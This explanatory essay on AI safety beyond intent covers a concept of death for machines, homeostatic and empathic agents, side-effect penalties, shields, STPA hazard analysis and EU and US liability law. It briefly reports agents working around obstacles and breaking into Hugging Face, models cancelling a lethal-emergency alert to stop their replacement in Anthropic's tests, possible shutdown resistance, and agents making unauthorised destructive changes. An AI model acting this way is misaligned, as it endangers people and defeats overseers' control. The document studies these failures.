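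AI systems can also work around obstacles while pursuing a harmless goal. OpenAI's agents replaced their lost message channel within days, apparently for the sake of their test results. If they had been doing something dangerous, their lack of malice would not have made them easier to contain.

A dangerous process can persist without clever behaviour. Sienicki and Sienicki note that memory, scheduled tasks and an organisation's dependence on a service can all keep a process going without any desire for self-preservation. If hospitals and banks relied on a faulty system, their managers might hesitate to switch it off because that would also hurt people. Switching off one copy might not stop the others, or undo what people had already done on its advice.

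Whether a failure becomes a catastrophe may depend more on whether people can stop it than on whether anyone intended it. A single blunder by a system that people can switch off will probably do no more damage than past industrial disasters, so Shah and colleagues may well be right to rank mistakes below misuse and misalignment. But a system that keeps finding ways around its safeguards in pursuit of a badly chosen objective would be far more dangerous, even if nobody intended the harm.

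## Would a concept of death make AI systems safer?

An AI system that understood that people die and that death is permanent might avoid killing people in situations its designers never listed. It might also be better at killing them if it had a reason to. Both effects depend on what it means to understand death, which researchers have worked out most carefully for animals.

Ants carry their dead out of the nest because they react to oleic acid, which dead ants give off. They will also carry out a live, moving ant that an experimenter has sprayed with it. Rats bury anaesthetised rats, and even pieces of wood, that carry the chemicals of a decaying carcass. The philosopher Susana Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, calls this kind of fixed reaction to a cue *discrimination*. A concept of death requires *classification*, which involves some grasp of what it means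 to be dead. An animal that classifies can respond to the same cue in different ways, and can discover its mistake if an animal it took for dead gets up.

Developmental psychologists divide the scientific understanding of death into seven components, which children take about ten years on average to master. Very young children often think that death is reversible, like sleep. Monsó keeps only two of the components in her *minimal concept of death*:

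| Component | Meaning | In the minimal concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-functionality | The body and mind stop working | Yes |
| Irreversibility | The dead cannot come back to life | Yes |
| Universality | All living things die, and nothing else does | No |
| Personal mortality | Death will also happen to oneself | No |
| Inevitability | Every living thing dies eventually | No |
| Causality | Death results from a breakdown of bodily functions | No |
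| Unpredictability | Nobody can know the exact time in advance | No |

An animal has a minimal concept of death if it can recognise, with some reliability, that some dead individuals have stopped doing what living things of their kind normally do and cannot start again. Monsó argues that this does not require knowing that everyone dies. If we learned that some people will live for ever, the news that Smith had died would still mean what it means now. Nor does the concept require knowing what causes death, since people can have a concept of arthritis without knowing what causes it. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2021) argue that the concept requires little cognitive complexity and is probably fairly common in nature.

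Monsó's minimal concept, though, does not require an understanding of what causes death, which is the most useful component for safety. Suppose a robot fills a shipping container with nitrogen to suffocate insects in the cargo, and a stowaway is asleep inside. With the minimal concept alone, the robot could recognise afterwards that he was dead. To save him, it would have to connect nitrogen with a lack of oxygen, and a lack of oxygen with death. Monsó says this component, causality, would help an animal avoid danger.

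### Cars, games and language models

The braking car from the first section is closer to the ants than to a child. Its planner predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking, which is a small part of what living people do, but it has no category for someone who has permanently stopped doing what living people do. It would give a corpse the same harm score as a living pedestrian of the same weight, but this does not make the car brake any worse.

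A game-playing agent may "die" thousands of times in training. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that a terminal state in such training is usually just a reset, after which the agent starts again, and may even represent success. They call an agent *mortal* only if it can reach states from which it cannot continue and no outside reset will rescue it.

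The agent might come closer to a concept of death in how it treats other characters. If it stops aiming at enemies that have fallen, it may have learned that they won't get up, or it may be reacting to a change of colour, much as ants react to oleic acid. A researcher could test this by giving a live enemy the colours of a dead one and seeing whether the agent corrects itself once the enemy moves.

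A language model trained on human writing has learned from obituaries, medical textbooks and ghost stories. It can usually state all seven components, tell a dead character from a sleeping one, and let a ghost speak if the story requires it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against treating such fluency as proof of human-like understanding, but also against dismissing it because the model only predicts the next piece of text. According to the paper, current models have functional understanding in limited domains but lack the body and stable internal state that human-like experience would need. This is a general judgement, and the paper does not test what models represent about death. But Monsó's standard requires flexible classification, not experience, so a language model is a much stronger candidate than the car or the game-playing agent.

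### Describing, representing and acting

A system may describe death correctly without using that knowledge when it acts. Researchers can check its descriptions by asking it questions. To find out whether a network represents death internally, they could look for a pattern in its activity that tracks whether a person in a story is alive, then alter the pattern and see whether the rest of the story changes. To test whether death affects its choices, they could change only whether an outcome is fatal and see whether it chooses differently. The hospital's ambulance software would fail this last test, although it forecasts deaths accurately.

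An experiment with simulated agents shows how information about another's need can have no effect. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) based the experiment on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the Partner, which cannot feed itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and an agent with high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low at each step it doesn't eat. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

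The Possessor tries to reduce a quantity called its *drive*, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. In some versions of the experiment, the Partner's drive also counts:

D = D(Possessor) + w × D(Partner)

Yoshida and Man set the weight w to 0.5 in these versions and to zero in the others. With w at zero, the Possessor rarely passed any food, even when it could observe the Partner's energy, and the runs stayed short. With w at 0.5, it shared food and both agents lasted much longer. If it could also observe the Partner's energy, it passed food more often when that energy was low.

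The formula explains why observation alone had no effect. Suppose the Possessor is high and the Partner is low. Passing the food carries a 10 percent chance that the Possessor's own drive rises by about 2.9, an expected loss of 0.29. It also lowers the Partner's drive by 2.9, which is worth 1.47 to the Possessor if w is 0.5 and nothing if w is zero. Looking one step ahead, the Possessor gains from sharing only if w is above 0.1, so better information about the Partner can't change the decision when w is zero.

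The result is partly built in, because the researchers included the Partner's need in the Possessor's reward. The agents were also tiny networks with nothing like a concept of death. When the Partner starved, the run ended, and the reward formula contained no penalty for that. The experiment therefore clearly demonstrates indifference, but it is weak evidence about how more complex systems learn to care.

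Tests on language models suggest that much richer knowledge of death can also fail to protect people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived, and the models may have treated it as fiction. But they are unlikely to have cancelled the alert because they didn't know that people die without oxygen.

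A model's behaviour can also change while its knowledge presumably stays the same. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes work in progress by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California. Lulla found it easy to prompt chatbots into callous and manipulative personas, but strongly kind prompts left them only neutral.

### The same knowledge for rescue and attack

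The best argument for giving a system a concept of death is that the concept can cover dangers nobody listed. A robot that understood what deprives people of oxygen could recognise the threat from nitrogen, a blocked vent or a sealed door without a separate rule for each. It could also learn from a single death. Monsó cites a study in which crows and their relatives avoided feeding where they had found a dead bird of their own species, though she thinks such studies reveal little about whether the birds understand death.

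A system has a reason to check before doing something that can't be undone. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues compare taking the lid off a glass jar with smashing the jar. Putting the lid back is easy, but restoring the smashed jar would take far more time and energy. They expect an agent that has learned this difference to be cautious about drastic actions in general. Filling an empty container an hour late would do little harm, but the robot could do nothing for the stowaway once he had suffocated.

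An attacker needs much of the same knowledge, because a system can't aim to cause a death that its model doesn't represent. Undark's *Book Review* (2025) of a later book by Monsó explains that understanding irreversibility lets an animal tell a dead individual from a sleeping one. The same distinction can help a rescuer judge whether help is still worth giving or an attacker check whether the attack has succeeded.

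Withholding the concept of death from an AI system would prevent only killings that the system itself intends. A landmine has no concept of death, but it can still kill as the person who buried it intended. Developers of language models largely no longer have the option of withholding the concept, because they would struggle to remove death from human writing and still have a useful model. These models can already describe death, so the practical question is how much weight they give it.

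### Giving machines something to lose

Some researchers want to make machines vulnerable to harm and able to protect themselves from it. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes robots that monitor and protect their own condition. The idea is based on *homeostasis*, the process by which living things keep their temperature, chemistry and other conditions within survivable limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot made of soft material with embedded sensors could detect and repair a cut in its skin. Man and Damasio think signals about a robot's condition could become the equivalent of feelings and help it deal with problems that nobody programmed it for.

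The argument relies on empathy to link a machine's own vulnerability to how it treats other people. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that current work on artificial empathy promotes "sociopathic behaviors" because it concentrates on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses. They propose a machine that is itself vulnerable and fully empathic. Damasio told Crable that such a machine must plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

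Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues suggest that an agent's own vulnerability could lead it to care for others. Their argument relies on *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. A dead agent has none, so an agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will avoid dying. Other agents can increase its options, by sharing resources or information, or reduce them. Over a long enough period, keeping others alive and capable may therefore benefit the agent.

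Yoshida and Man's results count against the last step. In their largest simulation, both agents could move, and either could become too weak to feed itself and need the other to bring food. Each therefore stood to benefit from keeping the other healthy. Yet agents trained only to maintain their own energy did not learn to help. Longer training or a different method might have changed this, but in these tests vulnerable agents learned to help only when the designers added the other agent's need to the objective.

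Vulnerability might still help a machine recognise distress. In another test, Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward "expression" of its energy level. The Possessor learned to read its own expression and then read the Partner's in the same way. With w at 0.5 and the Partner's expression visible, the pair survived for about 2,600 steps on average, against about 1,100 when the Possessor had not learned to read its own expression. But both agents produced their expressions in the same way. A robot that learned about distress from its own low battery would have much less information for recognising distress in a silent man in a container.

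Monitoring a machine's own condition can also protect people by luck. The Cruise car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of its monitor for mechanical trouble. That monitor was there to protect the car, but it helped her more than the software that was supposed to recognise people.

The main objection is that a machine with something to lose has a reason to defend it. Man and Damasio think that robots with feelings would not be dangerous if they also had empathy. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction, but suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world would be worse. That comparison assumes the stake will make the agent protect people as well as itself. Those aims conflicted in Anthropic's server-room scenario, where the trapped man was also a threat to the model.

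How far empathy would restrain such a machine depends on w, the weight it gives to other people's losses. Suppose a robot is overheating and can cool itself by venting steam into a corridor where somebody is standing. Venting would spare the robot a loss of 3 and cause the person a loss of 5. The robot vents if w is 0.5, because her loss then counts as only 2.5, but not if w is 10. In the second case, the high weight on her safety protects her, and the robot's concern for itself is only a reason to vent.

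Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, proposes a middle course in which a machine takes its own mortality into account but does not fear it. The machine would avoid needless damage because repairs are expensive, but if it lost its body, a backup of its software would keep the loss modest. Fisher's formula takes a weighted sum of a decision's effects on people's health, their well-being and the machine's mind, and allows any decision that does not make the total worse. The formula is more transparent than a feeling because engineers can read the weights. But, like the braking car's planner, it gives no weight to anyone the machine has failed to notice.

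Some objections concern the machine's welfare, since it might be able to suffer if the proposal worked too well. *Artificial consciousness* (2023) mentions that this concern has led to a call for a moratorium on artificial consciousness research until 2050.

### Leaving people out of the model

By contrast, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, recommend more research on safe AI that does not model human preferences, thinking or behaviour. A system with no model of people could not plan anyone's death.

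Their main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network and human experts review the plan. If the system has learned what experts approve of, it may produce plans that look good but aren't. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one plan in ten is safe and every safe plan passes the review. If 5 percent of unsafe plans also pass, about 69 percent of the plans that pass are safe. If the system's knowledge of its reviewers raises that 5 percent to 50, only about 18 percent of the plans that pass are safe.

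Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally swaps a plus and a minus sign, a system that solves abstract puzzles will solve them badly, but a system with an accurate model of what people value might pursue whatever they most want to avoid. A planner that scores injuries perfectly would choose the path that causes the most injury if the sign were reversed. Models of people also make it easier for a system to manipulate them.

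Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge drawbacks to building systems that don't model people. It is unclear how to get useful work from a system that knows nothing about people, because human preferences are the main source of information about what is useful. Many tasks involve people anyway; a transport network, for example, has to serve passengers. Designers who specify a task without referring to human wishes tend to omit things they care about. Systems that model people may also perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should build systems that model people either very well or not at all, but say their arguments are not decisive.

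These costs are severe when the goal is to prevent accidents. A car with no model of people would treat every pedestrian the way the car in the second section treated the woman underneath it. Trautman's robots also moved more safely through a crowd when their planner allowed for how people would respond. The proposal is better suited to a system that proves theorems than to one that moves heavy objects near people.

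A partial version might be more practical. A planner can represent where people's bodies are and what would injure them without modelling what would persuade or deceive them. Preventing collisions depends mostly on the physical knowledge, while Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about audits and manipulation mostly concern the psychological knowledge. Language models have both, because their training text is full of people explaining, persuading and lying to one another.

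### Concept, weight or competence?

The robot with the nitrogen shows how the three work together. Suppose opening the container to look inside costs 2 in lost time. The robot should look if

q × W > 2

where q is its estimate of the chance that filling the container will kill somebody, and W is the weight its objective gives to a death. If q is one in 1,000 and W is 10,000, the product is 10 and the robot looks. If it has no idea that nitrogen can kill, q is zero and it doesn't look, however large W is. If it understands the danger perfectly but W is only 1,000, the product is 1 and it still doesn't look. And if it does look but its camera can't pick out a man behind the crates, he dies anyway.

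A concept of death helps by raising q where it would otherwise be too low. In this case, a rule to open every container first would have the same effect without the concept. For a robot with one task, such rules, good sensors and a high penalty for injury will usually be easier to build and test than a concept of death, and a robot that avoids injuring people will also avoid most deaths.

A concept of death becomes more valuable as an AI agent's tasks become more varied, because nobody can write a rule for every way in which an agent with broad access to machinery, medicines or power supplies might kill someone. Such an agent would need to understand what kills people, including the causes that Monsó's minimal concept leaves out. But the weight it gives to avoiding deaths matters most. Without that weight, an agent that understands death is no safer than the hospital software, and its understanding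 makes it more dangerous if removing a person would serve its other goals.

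## Which safeguards and legal duties work without intent?

Even a system that understands death and weighs it heavily can kill someone it fails to detect. Builders and operators therefore need safeguards that don't depend on the system's knowledge or goals. The right safeguard depends on what is likely to go wrong. A method for finding overlooked situations won't fix a badly chosen objective, and if a car can't detect what is beneath it, changing its objective won't help.

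### Finding the missing situation

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method of hazard analysis called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). It starts with commands, rather than with a part that breaks as many older methods do, because a machine whose parts all work can still do the wrong thing for its situation.

Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of everything that controls the vehicle, with the feedback each controller receives. Next they take each command and work out when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might do any of these things. For the command "pull over after a collision", the third step might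 produce this table:

| Command | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The car doesn't pull over | It is standing in a motorway lane or blocking an ambulance |
| The car pulls over | Somebody is under it, or between it and a parked van |
| It pulls over too early or too late | Passengers are climbing out |
| It stops too soon or keeps going too long | It ends up across a cycle lane, or is dragging something |

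An engineer who has written down "somebody is under it" must then explain why the car might treat that space as empty. One possible reason is that no sensor covers it. The team might therefore require the car to stay still until a sensor or a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The first row shows that this rule can also create danger, so the team also has to decide how long the car may wait in a motorway lane.

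The table is easy to fill in after the Cruise collision. It is hard to know whether a team would have thought of a trapped person beforehand, although having to complete the sentence "pulling over is dangerous when..." makes it more likely. STPA also doesn't estimate how probable each danger is, and it needs a list of commands. That list is manageable for a car, but an AI agent that can type anything into a computer doesn't have one, so its engineers would have to analyse broad groups of actions, such as deleting files or sending payments.

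### DeepMind's four protections

Shah and colleagues name four protections against AI mistakes. Greater capability addresses the cause most directly, because mistakes come from a lack of skill or information. But skill can't always make up for missing information. Doctors often pass on important facts by talking to each other, so an AI system that reads only the digital records may choose the wrong treatment however skilled it is.

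Keeping AI out of extreme situations should rule out few uses, because an AI can rarely cause severe harm in a handful of actions when no adversary is involved. Shah and colleagues cite the agreement between American and Chinese leaders that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. They consider severe mistakes most plausible in military systems and in research, where an AI might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Military competition may tempt governments to ignore such a ban, so it could be weakest for military systems, where it is especially needed.

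Engineers can also set milder limits, such as restricting an automated vehicle to certain driving conditions, called its *operational design domain*. A shuttle might be allowed to drive only in daylight, on one mapped route, at up to 20 kilometres per hour. This reduces distribution shift, because engineers can test the shuttle in roughly the conditions it will meet. The shuttle can check the light and its position, but it may not detect that a crowd is behaving in an unfamiliar way. The speed limit helps even then, and also when the sensors miss someone, because at 20 kilometres per hour the shuttle has 16 percent of the kinetic energy it would have at 50.

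A *shield* is a separate check that an action must pass before the system carries it out. Shah and colleagues mention one that kept an AI system for cooling data centres within safe operating limits. *CASEL* (2026) proposes a more elaborate check for AI agents. It sorts actions by whether people can reverse them or compensate for them, and multiplies the estimated chance of an error by the estimated damage. If the result is too high, the agent may not act directly. Depending on the action, it may have to verify its information, ask the user a question, try the action in a sandbox, get human approval or do nothing. But the agent can still take an irreversible action directly if the estimated risk is low, so a shield that misses the same dangers as the agent may approve its mistakes. For example, a pressure sensor under a car would be a better check on the car's cameras than a second program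 that used the same pictures.

Shields also block safe actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a shield blocks 95 percent of dangerous actions and 1 percent of safe ones. Out of a million actions, it blocks 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 safe ones. More than 99 percent of the blocked actions are safe, so a person who reviews them may start approving them by habit.

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage from faults that get past every other protection. Suppose a fault injures one person per 100,000 trips on average, and engineers need 30 days after the first injury to find and repair it. In that time, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day would injure 0.3 more people on average, and one making 100,000 trips a day would injure 30. However, a small trial may end before a rare fault appears, and the next stage may take the fleet into conditions that the trial never covered.

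### Penalising side effects

All these measures leave the objective as it is. A robot that earns points only for crossing a room quickly still has no reason to spare a vase in its path. Because designers can't list everything a robot might break, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for disturbing the world:

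total reward = task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward, but won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the robot's ability to reach each possible state *s* of the world:

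d = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

R(x; s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the robot can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Suppose a robot can stand in ten places, and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach the ten states in which it is whole, so d is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. Suppose also that each step takes away one point, and that the path through the vase has four steps and the detour six. The path through the vase then scores −4 − 0.5β and the detour scores −6, so the robot takes the detour if β is above 4.

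Alexander Turner, one of the authors of the theorem about shutdown in the fourth section, and his co-authors proposed *attainable utility preservation* in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer gives the robot some extra goals, which it doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the formula:

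penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect for extra goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*, and a₀ is doing nothing. The scale is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, a₀) over the extra goals. Suppose one extra goal, reaching the window, is worth 8 whatever happens to the vase, and another, delivering the vase, is worth 6 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 6, and the scale is 14. If we ignore the small changes from ordinary movement, the robot takes the two-step detour once λ exceeds about 4.7.

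According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method made agents cautious but still effective even when the extra goals were randomly generated. The experiments took place in small grid worlds, which are far simpler than a room with people in it.

### How the penalties fail

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the world as the robot first found it, the robot has a reason to prevent changes made by others. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

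If the baseline is instead a world in which the robot never acted, the robot may undo the good it has done. Another belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the robot gets a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an unbroken vase counts as a disturbance. The robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. By the same logic, a medical robot might save a patient who would otherwise have died, and then reverse the treatment.

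Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for one step. To catch delayed damage, they also compare what would follow if the robot then stayed idle, so putting a vase on the belt incurs a penalty before the vase breaks. In their grid worlds, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation worked well with this baseline. They don't claim to have found every bad incentive, and their formulas suggest another. Once the robot has put the vase on the belt, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the penalty gives it no reason to rescue the vase. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction, so it would discourage the rescue. A robot that had knocked somebody down could have the same incentive not to call for help.

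Relative reachability was also meant to correct an older measure that penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. The simple version above does this only weakly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first puts half of the possible combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, so the penalty would do little to stop a robot that had already broken several from breaking the rest.

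For preventing fatal accidents, the main weakness of these penalties is that they may give a person's death little or no weight. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, which a stranger's death may hardly affect. Relative reachability would count the death only if the robot's states distinguish a living person from a dead one. Even then, the simple version would give the death the same penalty as a broken vase. The paper therefore lets the agent pursue its objective only within a limit on harm to the people affected. This is a better order of priorities, but the agent still has to predict the harm.

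Overman and Bayati add that the original method requires calculating the best achievable result for every extra goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee a particular failure rate. Their version uses scores from several overseers and adjusts the weight of the penalty based on observed failures. Because this adjustment requires some failures to occur, the method is better suited to preventing software errors than deaths.

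### Harmless requests with harmful results

Recent tests suggest that language-model agents still cause many side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 ordinary office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent made a change that the user hadn't authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Among runs that met the user's goal, the figure was 12.8 percent. Vague requests caused the most trouble. For example, when two emails fitted the user's description, agents often picked one, although they had been instructed to ask. The study didn't measure how much damage the unauthorised changes did.

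*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 150 programming tasks. In one, the agent had to write a script that added the contents of one file to another and could run again without adding them twice. The agent prevented duplication by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95 percent of the tasks correctly, but only 37 percent without causing the specific harm the researchers were checking for. These rates do not represent everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks that a weaker agent had already completed while causing the harm.

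All of these agents could pass a test for malicious aims. The requests were harmless, and an agent that empties a file to satisfy a requirement isn't necessarily trying to destroy anything. To find the fault, Chen and colleagues had to inspect the files afterwards, including the one the user hadn't asked the agent to change.

### Measures against harmful intent

Developers already put much effort into stopping malicious users. Some of that work also prevents accidents, but some has no effect on them or could make them more likely.

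| Measure | Against a malicious user | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | Blocks many open requests for help with an attack | Passes ordinary requests that lead to harm |
| Vetting users | Keeps some attackers out | Helps if it also ensures that users are trained |
| Protecting the model from theft | Keeps its safeguards in place | Doesn't affect the company's own copies |
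| Removing dangerous knowledge | Makes an attack harder to plan | May stop the system from foreseeing a danger |
| Limiting what the system controls | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Staged release | An attacker can wait for the full release | Exposes faults while few people are at risk |

Removing dangerous knowledge can do the most harm. A cleaning robot that knew nothing about poisonous gases would be useless to a poisoner, but it might mix bleach with an acidic cleaner and fill a bathroom with chlorine. Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar drawback. A developer may argue that a low score shows a model is safe from misuse because it lacks the skill to help an attacker. But lack of skill is one of the main causes of accidents, so the same score could be a reason for concern.

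Shah and colleagues argue that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also prevent harm from mistakes. This is plausible for a defence that blocks the dangerous result, such as a relay that disconnects an overloaded power line whether a saboteur, a scheming AI or a wrong maintenance record caused the overload. It is much less plausible for a defence that works by detecting bad motives. Shah and colleagues note that one of their main protections against misaligned AI, giving an overseer everything the system "knows", would miss side effects the system didn't know about, such as unexpectedly destructive properties in a new chemical compound it designed. To judge whether mistakes are likely, developers have to examine both the system and the setting in which people use it.

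### Holding people to objective standards

The law has a similar problem when liability depends on intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that such rules could let people escape liability by using software in place of a human. They propose *objective standards*, under which a court compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of intent. The responsible parties are the people and companies that design, train, use or host the system. A company that replaces an employee with a program should owe the public at least as much care as before.

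To protect liberty, the law sometimes requires proof of a person's state of mind. If speakers could lose a lawsuit over any honest mistake, some would stay silent. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect. When a legal rule requires intent, they propose that courts presume a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This legal fiction would let courts hold the people behind the program liable.

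Their worked examples concern defamation and copyright, not deaths. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for somebody, they would compare it to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers would have a duty to choose training material carefully, filter and test the outputs, and keep the system up to date. A warning label wouldn't excuse a poor design. The same approach would suit the hospital's ambulance software. A court could ask whether reasonable managers who had seen the forecasts would have kept prioritizing fuel, without having to decide whether the program or anyone else wanted patients to die.

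### Treating some AI conduct as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think Ayres and Balkin are too quick to say that AI has no intentions. Gervais and Nay see legal intent as a tool for assigning responsibility that was never simply a description of someone's state of mind. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, depending on five factors: how far it acts on its own initiative, whether it persists despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky its setting is. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

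The two proposals have more in common than the dispute suggests, because both hold humans responsible. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI and treat its conduct as evidence about the choices of those who built and used it. In their experiment, AI agents kept pursuing their goal in all 50 trials, even as one approach after another failed. They argue that a company that knows its agents behave like this can't credibly claim to be completely surprised by the harm that results. Releasing such an agent into a dangerous setting without safeguards might amount to *recklessness*, the conscious disregard of a serious and unjustifiable risk. Deliberately avoiding tests that would reveal the risk might not protect the company either, since courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

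The five factors would fit the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which acted on their own initiative and spent days finding ways around obstacles. They fit most of the accidents in earlier sections much less well. The ambulance software works in a risky setting, but it shows little initiative and its calculation is easy to explain. A court would gain little by calling its choices intentional, because ordinary rules on negligence and defective products already cover the managers and the makers.

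### Software as a product

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which largely kept it outside these rules. Gervais and Nay describe a gradual change, including in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, where the judge focused on the chatbot's design and its foreseeable effects.

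The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, defines software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or as an online service. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of a safety update, if the software was within the manufacturer's control.

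Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which would have made causation easier to prove in claims based on fault.

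### A death despite reasonable care

These rules differ most when nobody did anything wrong. Suppose a hospital uses a robot to deliver medicines. The robot's maker analysed the hazards, limited its speed, tested it alongside medical equipment according to current standards and released it in stages. One night, the beam from the robot's laser scanner reflects off a steel trolley onto the light sensor of a drug pump. The pump slows without an alarm, and a patient dies. The pump's maker and the hospital were just as careful, and no engineer had reported such an interaction before.

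Under a negligence rule, the family would probably receive nothing, because everybody took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intention wouldn't help either, since it covers only foreseeable consequences. Gervais and Nay's five factors would indicate a risky setting but hardly purposeful conduct, and nobody consciously ignored a risk. American product liability is known for being strict, but it might fail too, because design claims usually require a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced.

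The family would have a better chance under the European directive if the products were new enough to be covered. Patients are entitled to expect that a delivery robot won't interfere with a pump, or that a pump will withstand a passing robot. But a maker can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test covers knowledge available in the field even if the company lacked it, so an accessible paper on stray laser light could defeat this defence. Member states may also restrict the defence, so the outcome could depend on the country.

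Full *strict liability*, which Ayres and Balkin list among the possible standards, would make somebody pay even here. It would also affect how much a company uses a risky system. If unavoidable accidents kill one person per ten million deliveries and compensation is €2 million, the rule adds 20 cents to each delivery, and the hospital will drop deliveries that aren't worth the extra cost. Under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay those 20 cents, so the patients bear the risk. But strict liability could discourage machines that are safer than people. If a robot's maker had to pay for every death and a human porter's employer had to pay only for careless ones, a hospital might keep the porters even if they caused more deaths. Ayres and Balkin would avoid this by applying the same rule to AI as to humans.

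Compensation is a weak deterrent when the possible damage far exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose a firm worth €50 million runs a system with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of causing a €10 billion disaster. The expected damage is €10 million a year, but the firm can lose at most €50 million, so its own expected loss is only €50,000 a year. Lawmakers could require insurance, though insurers may refuse to cover such a large loss. Such systems therefore need limits on what they control before an accident happens.

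The law would treat a second death from the same interaction differently because the danger would now be foreseeable. A maker that knew of the first death and left its robots unchanged could be negligent or even reckless. But other makers can act on the danger only if they hear about it, and a settlement may keep the details private. A duty to report such accidents, and near misses in which the pump recovered in time, would be useful even when nobody was at fault.
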